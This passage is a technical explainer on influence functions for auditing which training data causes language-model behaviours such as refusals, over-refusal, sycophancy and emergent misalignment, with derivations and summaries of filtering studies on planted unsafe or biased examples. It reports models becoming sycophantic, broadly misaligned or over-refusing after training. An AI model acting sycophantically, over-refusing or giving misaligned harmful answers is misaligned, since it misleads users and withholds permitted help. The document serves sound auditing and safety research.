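Retraining a model without a source measures that source's effect directly, but it takes at least one training run per source, and more for every other way of dividing the data. An influence function estimates the result of this retraining from a single trained model. It combines each training example's gradient, which measures how the example's loss changes with the model's parameters, with the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the example were removed. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in 2017.

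### From one preference pair to a behaviour

The derivation, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) set out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, starts by changing the weight of one example. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$, $n$ the number of pairs and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise the average loss. Giving pair $i$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ changes the best parameters to

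$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ deletes the pair. Since $\hat\theta(\varepsilon)$ is a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero there for every $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+g_i=0,$$

where $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The slope is therefore $-H^{-1}g_i$. Following it from 0 to $-1/n$ estimates the parameters without pair $i$, and multiplying by the gradient of a target $f$ turns this shift into a change in behaviour:

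$$\hat\theta_{(i)}-\hat\theta\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i,\qquad\qquad f(\hat\theta_{(i)})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other preference pairs constrain the parameters. Removing one pair changes the parameters little in directions where the loss curves steeply.

The estimate can be accurate, as it is for an ordinary average. Deleting $y_i$ from $n$ numbers with mean $\bar y$ changes the mean by $(\bar y-y_i)/(n-1)$, and the influence function estimates this change as $(\bar y-y_i)/n$. With 100 numbers, the estimate is 1% too small.

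For DPO, the gradient of a pair's loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m_i)\nabla m_i$, where $m_i$ is the pair's margin. Deleting the pair therefore lowers $f$ if a small increase in its margin would raise $f$. A pair that the finished model orders correctly by a wide margin gets a score near zero, even if the model learned that order from the pair early in training.

### Targets for refusals and sycophancy

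The target must be smooth, and a measured harmful-response rate is a count of verdicts, which has no gradient. An auditor can use a difference in log-probability instead. For a set $X$ of harmful prompts, each with a written refusal and a written compliant response,

$$f_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{comply}}\mid x)\big].$$

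A fall in this gap means more harmful compliance. On harmless prompts, the same formula measures over-refusal, and a rise means more of it. For sycophantic agreement, $x$ contains a question, the model's correct answer and the user's objection, and the gap is between abandoning the answer and keeping it. Subtracting the gap measured with a neutral remark in place of the objection corrects for answers the model would have abandoned anyway.

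If the two responses were the only possible ones, the gap would be the log-odds of refusing. Raising it by 0.5 would then lift a refusal rate of 50% to 62%, but a rate of 99% only to 99.4%, so equal changes in the gap can mean very different changes in the rate. Real models can also refuse in many ways. It would be sensible to use several typical responses of each kind and to check on a few existing checkpoints that the gap moves with the measured refusal rate.

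### The link to Cook's distance

In linear regression, influence functions use the same residuals and leverages as the diagnostics from meta-analysis. Let $r_i$ be the residual of data point $i$, $x_i$ its list of predictors, $X$ the matrix of all predictors and $h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$ its leverage. The estimated and the exact shift in the coefficients after deleting the point are

$$\underbrace{-(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}_{\text{influence function}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{-\frac{(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}}_{\text{exact deletion}}.$$

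Putting the exact shift into the definition of Cook's distance, with $s^2$ as the residual variance, gives

$$D_i=\frac{r_i^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

Using the influence function's shift instead gives $r_i^2h_i/s^2$. The two agree when leverage is low. Trial 4 in the BCG data had a hat value of 0.81, so with $\tau^2$ fixed, the influence function would give only 19% of the shift that deleting the trial causes.

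The method can fail completely when a point's leverage is close to 1. In one test in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, 1,000 points follow a line with a slope of −1, and one more point lies at $x=y=1{,}000{,}000$. That point pulls the fitted slope to nearly +1. The fitted line then passes almost exactly through it, so the point's residual and influence score are both close to zero.

An influence score gives the signed change in one chosen quantity, so it is closer to DFBETAS than to Cook's distance. Here, the fitted model is the language model itself rather than an average of source effects, so leverage again describes how strongly the data can affect what the auditor cares about.

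### What changes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Preference tuning usually stops well before a minimum, and a network's Hessian can have zero or negative curvature in some directions. In practice, researchers therefore replace $H$ with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the curvature that can't be negative and adds a small constant $\lambda$ in every direction. For DPO it is

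$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^2\sigma(\beta m_i)\,\sigma(-\beta m_i)\,\nabla m_i\nabla m_i^{\top}+\lambda I.$$

Apart from the damping, this is the curvature of a logistic regression whose predictors are the gradients $\nabla m_i$. Results for logistic regression are therefore relevant to DPO, provided the model changes little enough that these gradients stay roughly constant.

The replacement also changes what the method estimates. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares its estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of with retraining. The PBRF gives the parameters reached by adjusting the finished model to fit the removed examples less well, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving the parameters far. Bae and colleagues had earlier found that influence estimates for neural networks match the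 PBRF better than they match retraining. An auditor's source effect is the result of running DPO again from the SFT checkpoint, so an influence score that accurately estimates the PBRF can still be a poor estimate of the source effect.

### EK-FAC, DataInf, TRAK and LESS

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $G$ would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so every practical method simplifies it.

- **EK-FAC** ignores curvature between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature as a product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then keeps the main directions of this product and measures the curvature along each of them again. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has a curvature block of $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, but the two small matrices have only 34 million together.
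- **DataInf**, designed for models tuned through small added matrices, replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. Each of those has a simple formula, so the method is fast, but the swap is not exact.
- **TRAK** treats the network as a linear model of its own gradients and projects these onto a few thousand random directions. The curvature matrix is then small enough to invert. It usually averages the result over several trained models.
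- **LESS** leaves out curvature and takes the cosine between the projected gradients of a training example and of the target examples, combined over several checkpoints.

LESS ignores the length of the projected gradients, so adding its scores over a source does not estimate the size of that source's effect. It is useful for ranking examples, but it can take a lot of compute. On about 270,000 instruction examples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Heo and colleagues needed 315 GPU-hours for LESS and 31 for influence functions with projected gradients.

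### Adding up the scores of a source

The standard estimate for deleting a group $S$ is the sum of its members' scores:

$$\hat I(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}q^{\top}g_i,\qquad q=G^{-1}\nabla f(\hat\theta).$$

The vector $q$ depends only on the behaviour, so an auditor with three behaviours applies the inverse three times and computes each pair's gradient once. The auditor can then regroup the scores by prompt dataset, response model or recipe with almost no extra computation, whereas retraining would need new runs for each grouping.

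One can also sum the examples' gradients before computing influence. In *TiKMiX*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this for whole domains of pretraining data and adjust the mixture during training. Their formula for group influence equals the sum of the individual scores, although they argue that such a sum misses interactions between examples.

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech used this approach to score 5.68 million documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026). They combined the results into one score for each of 576 categories, and literature had the strongest link to a test of social reasoning. Making the model unlearn the most influential literary documents lowered its test score more than making it unlearn random literary documents. This supports the ranking within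 literature but doesn't test whether literature matters more than the other 575 categories, which is the kind of comparison an auditor of sources needs.

Group scores are also relative. At an exact minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all examples add up to zero, and so do their scores. If every source contributed equally to a harmful behavior, each would score zero. Leave-one-source-out also misses redundant sources.

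### Why the sum misjudges duplicates

Suppose a number $\theta$ describes how far a model has picked up a habit, from 0 at the SFT checkpoint to 1 when the habit is fully learned. The penalty for moving away from the checkpoint adds $\theta^2/2$ to the training loss, each of $k$ identical pairs adds $(1-\theta)^2/2$, and no other pair affects the habit. Training then settles at $\hat\theta=k/(k+1)$. The table shows what happens when an auditor removes all $k$ copies.

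| Copies | $\hat\theta$ with all copies | Actual change | Sum of influence scores | Sum of exact single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

As the number of copies grows, the actual effect of removing them all rises, but the estimate falls. With nine copies, each pair has a tiny gradient because the model has already learned the habit from the other eight, so the summed estimate is a tenth of the actual effect. Computing the exact effect of deleting each pair separately hardly helps, because the model still learns the habit from the remaining copies.

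The sum instead overestimates the effect of adding duplicates. Starting from no copies, the influence function predicts that each new copy raises $\theta$ by 1, so the predicted increase for nine copies is 9, while the actual increase is 0.9.

The error can change the ranking of sources. A repetitive source with a strong effect may score below a small source with a weaker effect. For example, an additive score could underrate the delta-learning half of Dolci because it contains many redundant pairs.

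### Three corrections

Heo and colleagues add a second-order term for the curvature of the target. Let $u_i=H^{-1}g_i$, let $u_S$ be the sum of these shifts over the group, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Their estimate is

$$\hat I(S)=\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,\qquad u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S=\sum_{i,j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j.$$

The second term compares every pair of examples in the group. If the target is a loss that curves upwards, a pair adds to the term when both examples shift the model in similar directions and subtracts from it when they shift the model in opposite directions.

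They tested this against retraining on six combinations of small models and datasets, including handwritten digits, photographs and concrete strength. To make the task hard, they formed groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, and retrained without each group. The corrected estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the plain sum in all six settings, raising the rank correlation by up to 0.67. TRAK did about as well as the plain sum. An estimate can rank groups correctly but still get the size of their effects wrong, and none of the models tested was a language model.

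In their test on Llama, they selected 5% of an instruction dataset for each of seven tasks and tuned the model on it. The average score was 66.9 with the correction, 63.0 with random selection, 61.2 with LESS and 57.3 with the plain sum. On school mathematics, the model scored 19% when tuned on the plain sum's selection and 47% when tuned on random examples. This fits the idea that the examples with the highest influence scores tend to be redundant. But the test measured data selection, so it does not show how well the method predicts the effect of removing a source.

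The correction still uses the first-order estimate of the parameter shift, so it does not fix errors in that estimate. In the example with nine copies, the target $f=\theta$ has no curvature, so the correction is zero. If the target is the loss $(1-\theta)^2/2$, the correction raises the predicted increase from 0.009 to 0.013, while the actual increase is 0.495. A log-probability gap is a difference between two losses, so its curvature can be negative in some directions, and a positive term then does not necessarily indicate redundancy.

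Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the parameter shift instead. They recompute the curvature without each example, then add up the resulting scores. For logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing each example's influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is its leverage. The same correction is exact for deleting one example from a linear regression. When they removed 0.1% to 5% of the training data on five image, text and sound classification tasks, ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effects, while rescaled ones came close to the results of retraining. If all examples have similar leverage, the ordinary scores are too small by a similar factor and their ranking is still correct, but on a task of classifying cats and dogs the ranking was wrong too.

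The extra computation should be small for DPO too, since each pair adds only one direction to the Gauss-Newton matrix. But Rubinstein and Hopkins tested only logistic regression, and their guarantee of accuracy assumes that examples overlap little. For duplicates, rescaling is barely better than the plain sum, as the last column of the table above shows.

A more accurate option in their paper is a Newton step for the whole group, which recomputes the curvature with all the group's members removed. In the duplicate example, this gives exactly −0.90. But every group needs a new matrix inversion, which rules out a search through millions of subsets. An auditor with seven or twenty predefined sources could probably compute it for each one, at least with an approximation such as EK-FAC.

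Choi and colleagues use a cheaper version of the same idea. They keep the direction of the estimated shift $\Delta$ but change its length, using the share of the curvature that disappears with the group. If $G_S$ is the group's part of $G$, the shift grows by the factor

$$\alpha=\frac{\Delta^{\top}G\,\Delta}{\Delta^{\top}(G-G_S)\,\Delta}=\frac{1}{1-h_S},\qquad h_S=\frac{\Delta^{\top}G_S\,\Delta}{\Delta^{\top}G\,\Delta}.$$

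Here $h_S$ works like the leverage of the whole group. The nine copies account for nine tenths of the curvature, so $\alpha$ is 10 and the estimate again becomes −0.90.

A single factor cannot change the direction of the shift, though, and the gradients within a group may point in different directions. Choi and colleagues therefore split each group into two clusters with similar gradients and fit a separate factor to each. One factor predicted the size of the effects better than the plain sum, and two factors did better still. For a logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, $R^2$ rose from 0.891 with one factor to 0.945 with two. For an image network with 1% removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. These tests used random groups, which are more varied than real sources. They also used the PBRF as the reference, and retraining may give different results.

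An auditor should report the variance of the scores within each source alongside their sum, because a sum near zero can mean either that the source's pairs have little effect or that large effects cancel. Some pairs in the OLMo 2 mixture rewarded harmful compliance and others rewarded over-refusal, so cancellation is a realistic possibility. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the plain sum also tended to be less accurate for groups whose members' scores varied more.

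### Finding a small set that overturns a conclusion

Sometimes the harmful examples do not share a known source. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, look for the small set of examples whose removal changes a result the most. They call the largest change that one can cause by dropping at most a given share of the data the maximum influence perturbation. Checking every set is usually impossible. Choosing 4 examples out of 400 already allows more than a billion sets, which would take 33 years at one second each. Their approximation works as follows:

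1. Choose a quantity whose sign or size determines the conclusion.
2. Compute every example's influence on it.
3. Select the examples whose removal should move it furthest towards the opposite conclusion, up to the chosen share.
4. Refit the model without them.

If the conclusion changes in step 4, it depends on those examples, but if it does not change, another small set might still overturn it.

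In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profits. Removing a small share of the data can change the sign of an estimate even when the sample is large. Suppose a million normally distributed measurements have a mean of 0.02 standard deviations. The mean is 20 standard errors above zero, but dropping the highest 1% of the measurements lowers it by about 0.027 standard deviations and makes it negative. A larger sample would shrink the standard error but not the effect of dropping 1% of the measurements.

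In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to leaderboards that rank chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how many votes they had to drop to change the top-ranked model.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
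| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Refitting the ranking confirmed each change. In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The top two models were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so their order was easy to reverse, which makes the result less alarming. MT-bench may be more robust because it uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, or because it compares only six models, which may be further apart in quality.

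Reward models use the same Bradley-Terry formula but have far more parameters, so these percentages are weak evidence of how fragile reward models are. An auditor could still use the method on a preference mixture to estimate how many pairs would have to be removed before the refusal gap returned to its value at the SFT checkpoint. A small number would indicate a concentrated signal that filtering might remove. Step 4 would then be a new DPO run, and the change in the gap would have to exceed seed noise.

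A large number would be harder to interpret, because the search relies on the additive sum and can fail because of masking. In another test in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, 1,000 points follow a downward slope and a distant cluster of ten makes the overall slope positive. When used to find the ten most influential points, the additive methods chose some from the cluster and some from the rest, and the slope stayed positive after refitting without them. Removing one point at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal identified exactly the ten points in the cluster. That takes a fraction of a second in a linear regression, but for a language model each step would need another training run, or at least another approximation of one.

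## How well does attribution find biased or harmful training data?

Researchers test attribution methods in two ways. In a detection test, they know which examples are bad, usually because they planted them, and count how many the method ranks near the top. In a retraining test, they remove the top-ranked examples, train again and measure the behaviour. The retraining test comes closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the detection test takes much less compute. The two tests can give different results because some bad examples affect the model more than others.

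### Biased labels in preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested detection directly on preference pairs. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH and flipped some labels to imitate two kinds of careless annotator, one who prefers longer responses (6.56% of labels flipped) and one who prefers sycophantic responses (4.17%). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each dataset and scored every pair with a compressed version of DataInf.

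The attribution target was the reward model's loss on a small validation set whose preferences went against the bias. A training pair was suspect if it raised this loss. The length-bias set had 2,629 pairs whose chosen response was helpful and short, and the sycophancy set had 171 pairs whose chosen response was helpful and objective.

The study reports the AUC, the probability that a random flipped pair gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other scores, such as the distance from the validation examples, reached about 0.6. At equal false-positive rates, influence functions also detected 5.3% more of the length bias and 14.8% more of the sycophancy than GPT-4o. That comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4o was asked which response was more helpful, not which label looked biased.

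An AUC of 0.71 is not much help for picking out single pairs. If the scores of flipped and ordinary pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary pairs would flag about 120 of the 630 sycophantic labels, along with about 720 ordinary ones. For length bias, it would flag about 320 of 980, along with about 700 ordinary ones.

As with a diffuse signal, averages over sources should be more reliable than individual scores. If 20% of the labels in one source and 4% in another were sycophantic, the sources' average scores would differ by only about 0.13 standard deviations. With 1,000 pairs from each source, that is still nearly three standard errors, although Min and colleagues did not test this.

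The method also found problems that nobody had planted. In the original HH data, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. The scores targeted length bias, but a wrong label can have other causes, so this does not show that length bias caused all 47.

Fifty validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC was only 0.62. Flipping the most suspect labels and retraining improved the reward model's accuracy, but that accuracy was measured on the same kinds of validation pairs that had guided the search. It is still unknown whether a language model tuned with that reward model would have become less sycophantic.

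The cost is modest. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and calculating influence from them took another 92 seconds.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert who labels 432 pairs and a non-expert who labels 8,218. Each simulated labeller is a formula that weights correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using the influence scores to adjust the non-expert's weights raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. A similar comparison might help when the sources are annotator pools, although real annotators also disagree about how correct a response is, which the simulation rules out.

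### Pruning a preference dataset

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on about 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of human choices between two summaries of the same post. They scored each training pair by its influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained the model.

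Removing 10% of the pairs worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of them, but this gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the best of several pruning levels will tend to look better than it is. At 10%, influence functions did beat the other ways of choosing pairs to remove.

Gradient similarity, a simpler score that leaves out the curvature, was no better than random choice at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, compared with 56% when influence functions chose the pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters mainly for pairs that contradict the rest of the data.

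To save computation, they kept only pairs with at least one very short summary and deleted the original posts. The reward model therefore could not check whether a summary was accurate, and many pairs that look mislabelled without the post may be labelled correctly. This makes the experiment a weak test of pruning, and its small gain is little evidence of how well pruning would work on larger datasets.

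### Unsafe examples hidden in ordinary chats

The next tests use SFT data, where each example has one response instead of two. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 or 65 unsafe examples among about 41,600 ordinary chats and added over 100 examples in which the model refuses an unsafe request. The paper gives the unsafe share as below 0.025%, but it is about 0.2% based on the paper's own counts.

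DABUF ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a target set. Using the model's own unsafe outputs as the target worked poorly, because a long harmful answer consists mostly of harmless words, which dilute the signal. The researchers therefore had a classifier flag fewer than 200 suspicious training examples and used the ones that human reviewers confirmed as unsafe. DABUF thus finds more examples like those a classifier and reviewers have already identified. The target examples also come from the training data being ranked, which probably improves DABUF's detection scores.

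The strongest competitor was WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses. For each method, Pan and colleagues removed the 100 top-ranked examples and retrained. The table shows how many test prompts then produced an unsafe response.

| Model and unsafe data | No filter | WildGuard | DABUF | Ordinary chats only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
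| Llama 3 8B, XSTest-Response | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | 27 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest-Response | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

DABUF did better in every row, but in two of the four rows the difference was a single prompt. It did better on XSTest-Response even though WildGuard had detected the unsafe examples more accurately. Gemma also became safer after filtering than after training on ordinary chats alone, presumably because the filtered data still contained refusals.

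Attribution has a clearer advantage when no suitable classifier exists. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations. The 100 examples that DABUF ranked highest included 61 of the biased ones with Llama and 67 with Gemma. Removing those 100 reduced a measure of gender bias from 0.16 to 0.14 in Llama and from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma. A filter that compared only the meaning of the texts found 50 biased examples, but Llama's bias rose to 0.28 after retraining.

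In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution became substantially less accurate when the harmless examples included refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe data in topic and style. No method was best on every task in the benchmark, and ordinary classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution.

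This problem may be smaller for preference pairs. A pair that rewards refusing a request and a pair that rewards complying with it share a topic, but their gradients should point in roughly opposite directions, because DPO trains on the difference between the two responses in each pair.

### Scoring data against a concept

An influence score depends on its target, and a single harmful response describes a general trait poorly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the target on a direction $v$ in the model's activations, such as one that separates malicious responses from ordinary ones. If $a(x;\theta)$ is the activation on a test input $x$, the target becomes $f_v(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta)$, and the rest of the influence formula stays the same.

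They also derive two cheaper scores. Ignoring the curvature, and treating the activations on training and test inputs as if they responded to a weight change in the same way, leads to

$$v^{\top}\big[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\big],$$

where $y_i$ is the training response and $y_i'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. This is the projection difference. Dropping the second term gives the vector filter, $v^{\top}a(x_i,y_i)$, which measures only how strongly the training response shows the trait. The projection difference seems better suited to an audit, because an example that merely repeats what the model already does teaches it little. It would also address the failed prediction for the harmlessness part of HH, where even the chosen responses were less safe than the model's own.

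Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,170 with concept influence, which also needs a compute-intensive curvature estimate beforehand. At those rates, 260,000 examples, about the size of Dolci, would take 4, 10 and 85 hours.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, insecure code, harmful medical advice and faulty solutions to maths problems. Concept influence separated good from bad data better than ordinary influence functions. The scores that need little compute did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths, which does not look malicious.

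Another test used OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on all of the English part raised a 100-point "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 and an instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score. This is encouraging for natural data, but the full English set raised the evil score only slightly, and part of the difference may come from training on less data.

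### When every example is harmful

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested whether all bad examples contribute equally to this effect. They tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions misaligned. They trained 12 models for each filter, with different random starting weights and data order, so seed noise should affect their results less than in most of these studies.

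Removing a random 20% of the examples changed almost nothing. Removing the 20% with the highest influence lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55%. Choosing which examples to remove by WildGuard's scores had much less effect. The order also held in the middle of the influence ranking. Among models trained on separate tenths of the data, those trained on more influential tenths were generally more misaligned.

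Influence scores can distinguish bad examples, but filtering by them did not solve the problem, partly because the data was redundant. Training on a random 5% of the advice already produced the full misalignment rate, so the 80% left after filtering was more than enough.

A second experiment used equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering with EK-FAC left the models slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard, probably because the examples it removed had more effect. Influence scores can therefore help to decide which examples matter most when nearly everything in a dataset is harmful, or when a classifier finds thousands of suspect examples.

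The attribution scores did not transfer well between models. Every model that Paulo and colleagues tried became misaligned, but filtering worked best with the model's own scores. For career and educational advice, rankings from some models were negatively correlated with each other, while rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor who scores data with a small substitute model could therefore blame the wrong examples.

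It is also unclear why some examples affect misalignment more than others. The influential ones tended to be more confident and more obviously wrong, such as advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. But selecting data by these properties changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

### When filtering does no better than chance

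The clearest negative results come from Rosser and Lee (2026), who tried to remove seven behaviours that Olmo 3 shows after SFT. These included bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a politically liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked 25,000 SFT examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and an LLM judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

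Refusal was the only behaviour that fell reliably more when the highest-ranked documents were removed than when random ones were. Removing the 10% of documents ranked highest for the phrase "your feelings are valid" did not make the model say it less often, although only 0.2% of the documents combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". In another test, the model used bold just as often after every bold marker was deleted from the training data.

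The methods had some use. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats and, for each method, removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method | Bad examples found | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.2% |
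| Activation differences | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0 | 0.0% |

The last row matters for an audit of sources because it shows that someone who knows where each example came from can do as well as the best method by removing the whole source, without scoring any examples.

EK-FAC found slightly more bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less. This seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, whose EK-FAC scores picked out the bad examples that mattered most. The difference may be due to their target, which contrasted aligned and misaligned answers to the same question and so cancelled features that all answers share. Seed noise could also partly explain the EK-FAC result in the table.

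The planted test was also easier than the real one. Financial advice differs from ordinary chat in topic as well as quality, so a method could succeed just by separating the topics. That would not work for bold text and balanced arguments, which occur in all kinds of documents.

### Was the behaviour already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. The signal may be spread too thinly across the data for any filter to remove, or the model may have learned the behaviours earlier, as part of a general assistant character, so that almost any chat data brings them out.

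The second explanation has some direct support. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, the model still developed the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Before SFT, Olmo 3 goes through mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on 100 billion tokens. Those tokens already include the Tulu 3 SFT data. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

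By contrast, training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought it back. This is good evidence that particular examples teach refusal. As a simple control, an audit could first tune the model on an unrelated part of the data. If the behaviour appears anyway, removing examples that resemble it is unlikely to help.

The assistant-character explanation doesn't fit every behaviour, though. Rosser and Lee cut off responses just before a behaviour appeared and let both checkpoints continue. The mid-trained model showed most of the behaviours by itself. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so SFT apparently taught both, yet filtering removed only refusal. A diffuse signal or a poor ranking more likely explains why filtering didn't remove validating feelings.

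The LLM judge may well have ranked the documents poorly because of its prompt, which told it to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. That could have led it away from the few documents that contain the phrase itself. But the probes and EK-FAC also failed, and this explanation does not apply to them.

The reduced set-up also limits the results. Rosser and Lee trained small added matrices on a 1% sample of the SFT data, and only 49% of the resulting model's responses were usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the official model. They tested each behaviour with only 100 questions. In this set-up, a filter that merely disrupts training can look successful. For example, one probe filter seemed to remove references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also resembled the mid-trained one on every other behaviour.

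Commenters on the work disagreed about the cause. One argued that the features that evoke an assistant character may be spread unrecognisably through the text, which would combine both explanations. Another attempted a quick replication of the experiment on bold formatting. The mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers when given a chat template, compared with 29% in the original measurement, and removing bold from the right part of the data did help. The replication used different questions, so it is only weak evidence, but the bold result looks less secure than the refusal result.

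All of this concerns SFT. The assistant-character explanation is less convincing for preference tuning, at least for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to delta learning. Reversing the preference labels almost eliminated sycophantic agreement, which should not happen if any chat data brings it out.

### What influence scores track

If removing the top-ranked examples doesn't change the behaviour, the scores may be tracking something else. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one model on a full pretraining corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property. They then took test cases that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

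The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. Each grammatical test case had a correct and an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two versions. The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property, for the best of three influence methods and the largest model trained on each corpus.

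| Property | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there is" or "there are" | up to 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| Facts | 35% (mixed corpus), 26% (Wikipedia) |
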